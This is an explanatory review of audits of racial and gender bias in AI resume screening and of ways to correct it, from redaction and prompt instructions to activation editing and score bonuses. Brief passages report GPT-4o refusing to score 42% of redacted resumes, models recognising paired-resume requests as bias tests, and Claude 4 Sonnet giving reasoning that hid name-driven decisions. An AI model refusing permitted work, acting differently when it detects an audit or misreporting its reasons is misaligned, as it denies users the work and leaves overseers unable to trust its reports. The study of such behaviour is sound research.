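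Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. They propose that developers first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutrality, but they did not test this hypothesis. The models they compared also differ in size, training text and many other respects, and only one is from 2023. The newest, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, which does not fit a steady move toward neutrality.

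Vohra and Ravikiran found even smaller effects. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering job applications, loan applications and medical triage. The models rated one application at a time, gave a yes or no, or ranked four together. The main analysis consisted of 36 planned comparisons. For each format in each field, it compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with White names, and women's names with men's. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. After correcting for this, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences.

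An application's position in the list affected its ranking about as much as the name on it did. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't establish which effect is larger.

A finding of no penalty is informative only if the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore reported a detection floor for their main tests. This is the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. For hiring, the floor was 0.05 standard deviations for ratings but 0.22 for rankings. The ranking tests could easily have missed a standardised penalty of 0.2, which is enough to lower the impact ratio to 0.69 when 10% of A passes.

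They later added 3,000 ranking requests for hiring, which lowered the floor to 0.07. The combined data showed that a ranking penalty against Black applicants larger than about 0.05 standard deviations was unlikely. Even a penalty of that size would reduce the number of Black applicants selected by about 8% if 10% of White applicants passed.

The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the data and tested whether their analysis could recover them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero, so the method could not reliably distinguish effects that small from no effect. The disparities were planted in the triage rankings, so the results are only indirect evidence about the hiring tests.

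Models may also behave differently when they recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model sets of four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked it what each request had been for. It described 89% of these requests as a test of fairness or bias, but never described requests with a single application that way. For most of their ranking tests, they therefore mixed strong and weak applications and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

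### Wilson and Caliskan's ranking study and its correction

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models are an older kind of system that ranks resumes by how similar they are to a job description. The researchers gave 554 resumes the surname Williams and first names typical of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, then compared the resumes with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Names of White men did better than those of Black men in every test.

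The original paper also reported that the models favoured men's names over women's. According to the recruiting-software company Pin, Wilson and Caliskan published a correction in August 2026 because a bug in their code had reversed every result on gender alone. In the corrected figures, women's names did better in 51.9% of tests, men's names did better in 11.1%, and there was no significant difference in 37%. The bug did not affect the results on race or on combinations of race and gender, which a team at Salzburg University has since replicated. The old figures still appear in other sources, for instance Wilson and Caliskan's (2025) summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

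The 85.1% is the share of tests with a significant result, and in a large test even a tiny penalty can be significant. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, used the same data to estimate the size of the penalty. For one of the models, they took the top 50 resumes for each job and compared the selection rates of White and Black men. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings.

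That average exaggerates the bias. Wilson, Kang and colleagues always divided the lower rate by the higher one, whichever group it belonged to, so chance differences also push the ratio below 1. If a coin flip decided which group got each of the 50 places, the average ratio would be about 0.81, and 48% of rankings would fall below 0.8. Real rankings don't behave exactly like coin flips, partly because many copies of the same resume compete with each other, but a ratio of 0.763 calculated this way is still much weaker evidence of a large penalty than it would be if the same group's rate were always the numerator.

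### Why audits disagree about the direction

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Wilson and Caliskan tested models with extra training for tasks such as matching documents to a query, while Gao and colleagues tested chat models, whose results changed direction between 2023 and 2024. But the age of the model can't fully explain the disagreement, because tests of GPT-3.5 also conflict. GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to Black applicants and women in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also used different jobs and application materials, and one asked for a rating while the other asked for a yes or no.

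Vohra and Ravikiran's audit followed up an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They found no such reversal in hiring. However, their models could give tied ranks, so a reversal might still occur where a model has to put equally qualified people in order.

Forced choices can make a bias appear to point the wrong way. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) told six models to choose between two equally qualified candidates. They listed the candidate from the historically privileged group first in every pair, then repeated the test with the order reversed. All six models favoured whoever came first, but when the results from both orders were averaged, all six leaned toward the marginalised candidate in hiring. Claude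 Sonnet 4.6's preference for the first candidate was about seven times as strong as its demographic preference, so the original order alone would have suggested a strong bias toward the privileged group.

The result also depends on the length of the resumes and, even more, on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan found that shortening the resumes, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. In their main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. Matching the names' frequencies differently could change which race the models favoured in most tests.

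Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for familiar names. A Black applicant with a rare name is penalized either way, but if name familiarity is part of the cause, a correction based on race would miss White applicants with rare names and overcorrect for Black applicants with common ones.

The wording of the job advert can also change the direction of the penalty. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a penalty for women when adverts used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence. Adverts with "communal" language, which stresses traits such as cooperation and care, partly reversed it. An employer who averages over both kinds of advert could find almost no penalty overall while women lose points for some jobs and gain them for others. Estimating the penalty separately for each type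 of job is therefore worthwhile if there are enough resumes.

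## Removing group signals before the score is computed

An employer whose audit finds a penalty can try to stop the system from applying it, instead of adding points afterwards. In the equation for the observed score, the penalty is the term $\delta G_i$. Employers can delete names to try to keep the system from detecting an applicant's group, which would make $G_i$ 0 for everyone. They can also tell the model to ignore demographics, or edit its internal state, to try to shrink $\delta$. Another option is to score every resume under several groups' names and average the results, so that the applicant's real name no longer affects the score. None of these methods requires the employer to know which group an applicant belongs to.

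### Redaction

Redaction software deletes names, contact details and other identifiers from a resume, or replaces them with placeholders, before the ranker reads it. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, tested this step in a CV sorter that a national platform for academic vacancies already uses. The software combines fixed text patterns with a model that recognises names, and it keeps university names because they help to judge relevance. On 300 synthetic CVs it removed every email address, 87.9% of phone numbers and, at first, 92.3% of surnames. Middle initials caused some of the misses; for example, the software found no name in "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing this raised surname removal to 96.6%.

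Group signals that redaction misses can be hard to notice. Suppose the surname is the only clue to an applicant's group, the penalty is 2 points, and redaction misses 3.4% of surnames. The group's average penalty falls to about 0.07 points, too small for most audits to detect, but applicants whose surnames it misses still lose the full 2 points. Employers should therefore test the redaction software on the kinds of names their own applicants have.

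If the name is the only clue to a candidate's group, software that detects and removes it also removes the penalty. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, used a filter that caught every name. With names visible, women had an advantage of 0.139 points on a ten-point scale, and redaction reduced it by 0.135. Only random variation could remain, because the male and female versions of each resume were identical without the name. However, GPT-4o refused to score 42% of the redacted resumes, apparently because the name placeholder triggered its safety filter, so the redaction results cover only the other four models.

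Real resumes usually contain other clues. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for resumes with the same work history, education and skills. The men's versions had a man's name, "Mr.", "he/him" and descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead". The women's versions had the female equivalents and descriptions such as "empathetic" and "people manager". The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, depending on the model and the recruiter role in the prompt.

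Keita and colleagues then recombined the names and descriptions on 300 of the resumes and tested four models, each in two recruiter roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate detectably in four of the eight cases, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all eight. Deleting names, titles and pronouns would therefore have left a substantial part of the gap. It is less clear how much of the remainder is a group penalty, because "technical lead" also describes a person's work. A model that gives credit for technical leadership would score the phrase highly whatever gender it suggested, and that effect belongs in $Q_i$.

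### What models infer from redacted resumes

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the clues left after redaction affect hiring scores, and reached different conclusions. For *Beyond the Name*, from September, Chen and Xiao wrote 20 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One was a control without ethnic markers. The other 30 covered five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) at three levels of obviousness, with two texts for each combination. Every version listed English as the only language.

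The nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model.

This ability had no detectable effect on screening, where any common difference between minority and Anglo scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. If scores had a spread of 10 points and 10% of Anglo applicants passed, a 0.13-point penalty would reduce the number of minority applicants selected by about 2%. Larger effects could still exist if they ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. The yes-or-no shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models passed every resume. All the base resumes met every mandatory requirement, so the models had little reason to reject any.

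The Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, from March, used 100 resumes, each written for a different local job advert. Each resume had 41 versions. One had no markers of ethnicity or gender, and the other 40 had markers such as speaking Tamil, being in a robotics club or helping at a mosque. There were five marked versions for each combination of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders.

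The 18 models differed in how much they favoured some groups, but their rankings of the groups agreed fairly well. When the models scored resumes separately, Chinese men had the best average rank among the eight groups, 2.25, and Malay women the worst, 6.64. Chinese men also came first when the models compared each marked resume with the unmarked version, even though ties were allowed.

The languages listed on resumes may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models in the Singapore study, could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. In a side test where the resumes differed only in the stated language, the Chinese version won most often with all four models tested. None of the adverts required a particular language, but a model might still give credit for Mandarin as useful for working in Singapore. Chen and Xiao ruled out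 both effects by giving every candidate the same language.

The studies also differ in how small a gap they could detect. The Singapore gap of about 6 percentage points was in top-score rates, and a very small difference in average scores can produce such a gap if it breaks ties at the top. Chen and Xiao had only 20 base resumes for the same measure. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from 20 independent resumes has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a 6-point gap. With 100 resumes the standard error is under 5 points, and combining many models can reduce it further.

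The Sydney result therefore makes a large effect on average scores unlikely for those models and resumes, but it doesn't rule out the kind of disparity found in Singapore. An employer can easily delete the list of languages if the job doesn't require those languages. Clues in descriptions of community work are harder to remove, because deleting the whole section may also delete relevant experience.

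### Instructions to ignore demographics

It is much easier to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender. The name stays in the text, so the method works only if the model can follow the instruction.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness. One explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them. The models read real resumes from information technology workers, with names that signalled race and gender, and decided whether to offer an interview.

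The instructions appeared to work when the rest of the prompt was short and generic. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some individual combinations reached 15 points. Women also gained an advantage over men, though generally a smaller one.

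Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those passages were probably not the main cause of the gap.

The generic prompts may have hidden some bias because they made the models lenient. Mistral Small passed 87% of candidates with the generic prompt and 40% with the realistic one. The same penalty produces a larger percentage-point gap when the pass rate is closer to 50%. Under the normal model, the gaps of 2 and 11 points correspond to about 0.09 and 0.28 standard deviations, so leniency explains part of the wider gap, but the bias still roughly tripled.

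The models' explanations did not reveal this. For 63 resumes, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, but none of its written reasoning mentioned race or gender. To find out whether an instruction works, an employer has to run a paired audit with the full prompt they use in practice, including any text about the company.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also tested telling the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Women's average advantage was 0.162 points without this instruction, and the estimated reduction with it was 0.023 points. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction might have removed up to about 40% of the bias. Giving the model a more careful role is no more dependable. When Keita and colleagues described the recruiter as a senior expert with fairness training, the salary gap narrowed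 for some models and widened for others.

### Editing the model's activations

Activation editing changes the numbers a model computes while it processes the resume. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long vector called an activation. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. If race does, moving every activation to the same position along that direction should make it harder for the model to use race.

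Karvonen and Marks found the directions by running the models on synthetic decision scenarios that signalled different groups. For race, let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be a layer's average activations for the White and Black versions. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each component by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$. The neutral value is halfway between the two averages along it:

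$$b=\frac12\left(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u\right)$$

When the model reads a real resume, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

For example, if the two averages lie at 3 and −1 along the direction, the neutral value is their midpoint, 1. Activations at 2.6 and −0.5 both move to 1, and their components at right angles to the direction stay the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early tests.

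The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also reduced bias from college affiliations, a signal that deleting names would not have removed. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates in alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

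A remaining gap of 2.5 points could matter to an employer with a strict cutoff. At a pass rate of 40%, the gap corresponds to about 0.065 standard deviations. If only 10% of the favoured group passed, a penalty of that size would give an impact ratio of about 0.89.

The loss of general ability varied by model. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU doesn't measure how well the edited models judge applicants.

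The edit also changed how many people passed. With the generic prompts, no model's average pass rate moved by more than 1.8 points, but with the realistic ones, Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole 13.5-point rise, because raising one group's rate to match another's increases the average by only about half the gap. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, so an employer with a fixed cutoff would need to reset it.

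Activation editing requires access to the model's internals, which employers don't have if they use a commercial model over the internet. It can also leave group information elsewhere in the activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests of several editing methods that pushed Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, from one gender toward the other. After the simpler edits, a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time. These results show that a change in a model's output doesn't prove the information is gone, although the edits tested differ from setting activations to a midpoint.

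### Counterfactual averaging

Counterfactual averaging leaves the model alone and changes the name on the resume. The system scores each resume once with a name from each group, and the applicant receives the average. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, describe the method for models that take the group as a separate input. For two groups, and ignoring noise, the resume version is

$$\tilde S_i=\frac12\left(S_i^A+S_i^B\right)=Q_i-\frac12\delta_i$$

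Here $\delta_i$ is the penalty for a B name on that resume. The applicant's actual name no longer appears in the calculation, so two people with the same resume receive the same score.

Suppose two applicants from B would both score 80 under an A name. The B name doesn't change Applicant 1's score but lowers Applicant 2's by 4 points. An audit of these two resumes would find an average penalty of 2 points, and a flat correction would add 2 points to each score.

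| | Score with an A name | Score with a B name | B name plus flat correction | Average of both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| Applicant 2 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 78 |

The flat correction puts Applicant 1 two points above someone from A with the same resume and leaves Applicant 2 two points below. It removes the average penalty but not the individual ones. Under averaging, both applicants get the same scores as their counterparts from A, 80 and 78.

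Applicant 2 is still 2 points behind Applicant 1, because averaging spreads the penalty on a resume over everyone who might have submitted it. An employer who is confident that the A-name scores are correct could instead score every resume under an A name, which would give both applicants 80.

Averaging can help even when the average penalty is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that swapping the name on a resume changed individual scores without consistently favouring one group. A flat correction would not fix this, because the gains and losses cancel out across the group.

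The weights need not be equal. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions a version that weights each prediction by the probability of the corresponding group. If 20% of the pool belonged to B and every resume had the same weights, Applicant 2 would score 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 76, or 79.2, regardless of the name on the resume.

The main drawback is the extra model calls. Covering four racial groups and two genders takes eight calls per resume, or 8,000 for 1,000 applicants. Using three names for each combination makes the result depend less on any one name, but raises the total to 24,000.

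The extra calls also reduce run-to-run noise, which can be a larger problem than the names. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of names on the scores given by two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Repeated scores for the same resume had a standard deviation of 4.11 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging eight calls would reduce GPT-6 Luna's standard deviation to about 1.5. Scoring a redacted resume eight times would reduce it just as much, so noise reduction alone is not a reason to vary the names.

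Like a paired audit, counterfactual averaging misses the effect of clues that stay the same in every version, such as membership of a women's engineering society. Some versions may also look odd, such as one that combines a man's name with that membership, and the mismatch might affect the model's score.

Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging gives both groups equal average predictions only if the other inputs are unrelated to group membership. They tested averaging on standard income, reoffending and credit datasets, where the inputs were related to group membership. It reduced the difference in selection rates by at most 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original models'.

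They also state that the remaining difference in error rates between groups is at most half the average effect of switching the group. This is not true in general. A model that ignores the group input has a switching effect of zero, but its other inputs can still cause it to make more mistakes about one group than the other.

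## Adding the same number of points to every member of a group

Sometimes an employer can't stop the system from applying a penalty. The vendor may not allow changes to how the software reads resumes, or the system may still react to clues that redaction leaves behind. The employer can still add points after the resumes are scored, but needs to know which group each applicant belongs to.

A flat correction changes the score to

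$$S_i'=S_i+c\,L_i$$

Here $c$ is the fixed number of points, and $L_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ is in group B in the employer's records and 0 otherwise. Everyone in B gains $c$ points, so their order and the differences between their scores stay the same. Only comparisons between the groups change. An applicant from B now ranks ahead of anyone from A whose original score was less than $c$ points higher.

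If the cutoff is $K$, a member of B passes when $S_i+c>K$, that is, when $S_i>K-c$. Adding 2 points to B's scores therefore has the same effect as lowering B's cutoff from 82.8 to 80.8. The lecture notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* list bonus points and separate cutoffs among seven ways to adjust test scores, and describe separate cutoffs as similar to bonus points but more explicit.

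*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) proves that when the number of places is fixed, the common cutoff rises after the correction, but never by more than the bonus. In the running example with 146 places, an applicant from A then needs an original score of 83.6 and an applicant from B needs 81.6, so the difference is still 2 points.

### When the correction is exact

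Substituting the equation for the observed score gives

$$S_i'=Q_i-\delta\,G_i+c\,L_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The two middle terms cancel if the penalty is the same for everyone, $c$ equals that penalty, and the employer's records match the groups the system detects. Only the qualification signal and the noise remain, so two equally qualified applicants from different groups are equally likely to score higher.

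In the running example, a 2-point correction raises B's selection rate from 4.6% to 6.9%, while A's rate stays at 10%. The impact ratio improves from 0.46 to 0.69, which is still below the four-fifths threshold. Reaching 0.8 would take a correction of about 2.75 points, and equalizing the rates would take 4.

The remaining difference comes from the 2 points of the score gap that the audit did not attribute to the penalty. Unequal selection rates therefore don't show that the correction failed. A better check is to repeat the paired-resume audit and add $c$ to the score of every version with a B name. If the correction is the right size, the average difference within pairs should be close to zero.

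Fixed bonuses can also be used to make the selected group resemble the whole pool, whatever caused the difference between them. Gale and Marian (2023) tested this in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, ranking about 80,000 New York City pupils by grades and test scores and selecting the top 5%. Low-income pupils made up 70% of the pool but only about 45% of those selected. Gale and Marian's algorithm repeatedly drew a sample of pupils, checked which groups were under-represented among those selected, and raised those groups' bonuses. The bonuses it found for one year's pupils also removed most of the under-representation the following year, so a school could publish them before anyone applied.

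The best bonuses for this goal can depend on how many people are selected. When Gale and Marian optimised for a range of selection shares instead of 5% alone, the largest bonus for attending a high-poverty school rose from 12 points to 18.5. By contrast, if bias lowers every group member's score by the same amount, adding that amount back is right at every cutoff.

Officials who guess the size of a bonus can badly overshoot their goal. Gale and Marian cite a points system for Paris high schools in which officials set the bonuses somewhat arbitrarily. At one school, low-income pupils received 83% of the places, while the goal was 40%.

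### Penalties that differ between applicants

The system may penalise an obvious group signal more than a faint one. Suppose it takes 4 points from the half of B's applicants whose names it recognises and nothing from the rest, an average penalty of 2 points. If the two halves are equally qualified, both should have a selection rate of 6.9%. Adding 2 points to every B applicant's score instead produces a rate of 10% for those with unrecognised names and 4.6% for those with recognised ones. B's overall rate is 7.3%, so the gap is hard to detect from the overall rate alone.

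A bonus that grows with the strength of the group signal would work better. Gale and Marian allow this by multiplying the bonus by a value between 0 and 1, such as the share of pupils at a school who are in economic need. An employer could multiply it by the strength of the group signal instead, if the audit had measured the penalty at several strengths.

The penalty may also depend on how good the resume is. Suppose weaker resumes lose 3 points and stronger ones lose 1, for an average of 2. Everyone near the cutoff of 82.8 has a strong resume, so a 2-point correction gives them 1 point too many, and 8.4% of B passes instead of 6.9%. The employer should use the penalty measured on resumes that score near the cutoff, although the estimate will be less precise because there are fewer of them.

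Some researchers assume that bias lowers scores by a percentage instead of a fixed number of points. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes models in which a hiring committee unconsciously divides one group's true scores by a number greater than 1. Suppose a system multiplies B's scores by 0.97. The average qualification signal in B is 68, so the average loss is about 2 points. If 2 points are added to every score in B, a resume worth 83 points, which had dropped to 80.5, rises only to 82.5, just below the cutoff. A resume worth 40 loses 1.2 points and ends up 0.8 points above its true score. The multiplication also narrows the spread of B's scores slightly, which adding a constant cannot undo.

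The right correction in this case is to divide B's scores by 0.97. An auditor can tell whether a penalty is constant or proportional by plotting the score difference within each pair against the score under the A name. The line is flat if the penalty is constant and rises with the score if it is proportional.

Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias*, corrected a proportional bias by dividing scores by a factor. They designed the method for clicks on search results, where researchers cannot change an item's group and keep everything else the same, so they had to estimate the factor without paired resumes. They assumed that both groups' true scores had the same distribution and chose the factor that made the corrected distributions match best.

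This assumption can turn a real difference into apparent bias. Vardasbi and colleagues multiplied one group's scores on an Indian engineering entrance exam by about 0.8, and in a second test by about 0.6. Their method estimated the factors as 0.727 and 0.547. Both estimates are about 9% too low, as one would expect if that group's original scores were about 9% lower than the other group's. A paired-resume audit avoids this problem.

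The penalty can also differ between jobs. If B loses 4 points in one job and none in another, a 2-point correction is wrong for both, even if the errors cancel in the employer's overall figures. Separate corrections solve this only if there is enough data for each job. Vardasbi and colleagues illustrate the risk of using too little data with three searches that each return two items from each group. Estimating the bias separately for each search corrects too little in one, too much in another, and helps the wrong group in the third. Pooling the searches works better if the bias is similar in all of them.

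### Capped and coarse scores

Suppose two applicants from group B score 98 and 100 on a 100-point scale. If the software caps corrected scores at 100, adding 2 points to both scores makes them tie. The employer can avoid this by allowing corrected scores above 100.

A cap on the original score is harder to deal with. Suppose a resume would earn 103 points without the cap. It scores 100 with either an A name or a B name, because the penalty for a B name only lowers the uncapped score to 101. The correction still raises the B version to 102. This hardly matters in the running example, where almost nobody reaches 100, but it would if the system gave many applicants the maximum.

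Coarse scores cause problems further down the scale. If a system rounds to the nearest multiple of five, a 2-point penalty lowers about 40% of B's scores by 5 points and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding 2 points to every B score then changes no decisions at a cutoff of 85, because a resume that fell from 85 to 80 only rises to 82. A resume that would have scored 80 under either name also rises to 82, ahead of every A resume that scored 80. If the employer has a fixed number of places and fills the last of them from resumes that scored 80 before the correction, everyone from B in that tie gets in before anyone from A.

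Gale and Marian had a similar problem with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Because they used its ten-point scale, the racial balance of the selected group jumped each time the selection reached another score. Bonuses still reduced the imbalance, but employers with coarse scores would do better to ask the vendor for the unrounded ones.

### Applicants in two affected groups

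The simplest rule for someone who belongs to two affected groups is to add both corrections. Gale and Marian's formula does this:

$$f_b(o)=f(o)+\vec A_f\cdot\vec B$$

The first term on the right is the original score of applicant $o$. The vector $\vec A_f$ records the applicant's groups, and $\vec B$ contains the bonus for each group. The formula fully corrects a bias only if the penalties for different groups add together.

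In An and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5, Black men scored lower than white men, but Black women scored 0.379 points higher than white men. An employer who corrected for race and gender separately, using the results for Black men and white women, would add 0.303 points to every Black applicant's score and subtract 0.223 from every woman's. Black women's lead over white men would then grow to 0.459 points. Each combination of race and gender therefore needs its own correction, which for Black women is a deduction of 0.379 points.

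Gale and Marian rule out deductions because people may see them as penalties. The employer can get the same ranking without deductions by adding 0.379 points to every correction. Black men then receive 0.682 points, white men 0.379, white women 0.156 and Black women none. If the employer uses a fixed cutoff score, it would also have to raise that cutoff by 0.379.

Even when the effects add up, an employer who uses bonuses to equalise representation cannot set each group's bonus separately. In the New York data, low-income pupils needed a bonus of only 1 point despite being heavily under-represented. Gale and Marian suggest that the bonus for attending a high-poverty school already made up for much of their disadvantage.

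### Wrong or missing group labels

An applicant from B who doesn't state their group gets no correction and stays 2 points behind. If 20% of B's applicants leave the question blank, the group's average shortfall is 0.4 points, but those applicants still lose the full 2 points.

Accurate records don't completely solve this, because the penalty depends on the group the system detects. Someone from A whose name is more common in B loses 2 points and gets no correction, while someone from B whom the system takes for a member of A gains 2 points without having lost any. A label based on the name could therefore work better for removing the penalty than the applicant's own answer, provided the system reacts mainly to names.

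A bonus also gives applicants a reason to misreport their group. A committee that reviewed a US government aptitude test in 1989 raised this concern in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. Public job offices adjusted scores by race and passed them to employers without stating the applicant's group. The committee expected that if this system became an important route to employment, some applicants would claim minority status at the job office but not at the workplace. The employer would then read the adjusted score as if it belonged to someone from the majority group.

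### Model updates

A correction can create new bias when the vendor changes the model. Suppose an update removes the penalty and the groups are equally qualified. If the employer keeps adding 2 points, 14.0% of B passes, compared with 10% of A. A's impact ratio is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold. If the update reverses the penalty, so that the model adds 1 point to B's scores on top of the employer's 2, B's pass rate rises to 16.3%.

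The effect on near-ties is larger. With run-to-run noise of 1 point, an unnecessary 2-point correction makes an applicant from group B outscore an equally qualified applicant from group A 92% of the time.

The results of Gao and colleagues imply that an employer who moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini would have had to reverse a correction for race at the first change and remove it at the second. It is therefore sensible to tie a correction to a specific model version and, when the model changes, to stop using the correction until an audit of the new version is complete.

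### A model that judged the same qualifications differently

A model can treat groups differently even when the average penalty is zero. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, five researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the company was already using. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining names, skills, experience, prices and other details in every possible way. The model rated each profile from 0 to 10 against 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 pairs.

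Women's names and Arabic men's names changed the average score by no more than 0.002 points compared with European men's names. Hoffmann and colleagues then estimated how much each qualification counted for each group, using a regression of the form

$$\text{score}=\alpha+\theta\,G+\sum_k\beta_k x_k+\sum_k\phi_k\,x_k G+\text{error}$$

Each $x_k$ marks one way the profile differs from an ideal candidate, such as having too little experience. $\beta_k$ is the effect of that difference for the comparison group, and $\phi_k$ is how much the effect differs for group $G$. $\theta$ is the difference between two ideal candidates, one from each group. A flat correction can offset $\theta$ but not any of the $\phi_k$.

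Among ideal candidates, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. Lack of experience reduced their scores by 0.071 points less than it did for men with European names, but having no completed projects or badge on the platform reduced them by 0.068 points more. The table combines these estimates and shows what would happen if the employer corrected for the 0.026-point difference.

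| Profile | Arabic-named man compared with European-named man | After adding 0.026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal candidate | −0.026 | 0 |
| Too little experience | +0.045 | +0.071 |
| No projects or badge | −0.094 | −0.068 |

No single constant would bring all three rows to zero. The effect of price on the score also differed between groups. Charging €100 a day less than the client offered lowered the score by 0.033 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names. Women lost more points for low prices but fewer for high ones.

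These differences are small. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so even the loss of 0.094 points is about 0.07 standard deviations. If 10% of the comparison group passed and everyone in the other group lost that much, the impact ratio would be about 0.88.

The bias also changed with the task. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the test with writers of search-optimised web content, women's names significantly lowered the average score. Names also had more influence when the model ranked three developers against one another than when it scored them separately. A correction calculated from separate scores for developers might therefore be wrong for writers or for rankings.

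### Name effects with no consistent direction

A flat correction cannot fix name effects that cancel out across a group, such as those in *Bias in the Tails*. In that April 2026 study, one model wrote a four-sentence summary of each resume, and another rated the candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The first three sentences of the summary stated facts from the resume, and the fourth assessed the candidate's fit. The summarising model saw each resume under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

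The hiring test used 5,000 sets of eight resume summaries written by Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries. When they rated the original resumes instead, some groups scored slightly but consistently higher than others. Black and Hispanic women tended to get the highest scores and White men the lowest. A flat correction could reduce that kind of difference.

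When GPT-4o-mini read only the sentence of assessment, its scores showed no significant difference between groups, so the correction would be close to zero. But the eight scores for the same candidate differed more than they did with the original resumes. The gap between the highest and lowest was at least 2 points in 14.0% of sets, up from 5.4%. With a passing score of 6, two versions of the same candidate got different decisions 8.8% of the time, up from 5.6%. With the full summary, this happened 4.4% of the time, so the facts in the summary seem to have made the ratings more consistent.

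Names were probably not the only cause of the large changes in tone. The researchers also had the models summarize resumes twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the assessment, running the model again without changing the name did so too. If the two effects were independent, they would have coincided only about 20% of the time. The assessments of many of these resumes were therefore sensitive to any small disturbance, and averaging several runs would help these resumes more than adding points to every member of a group.

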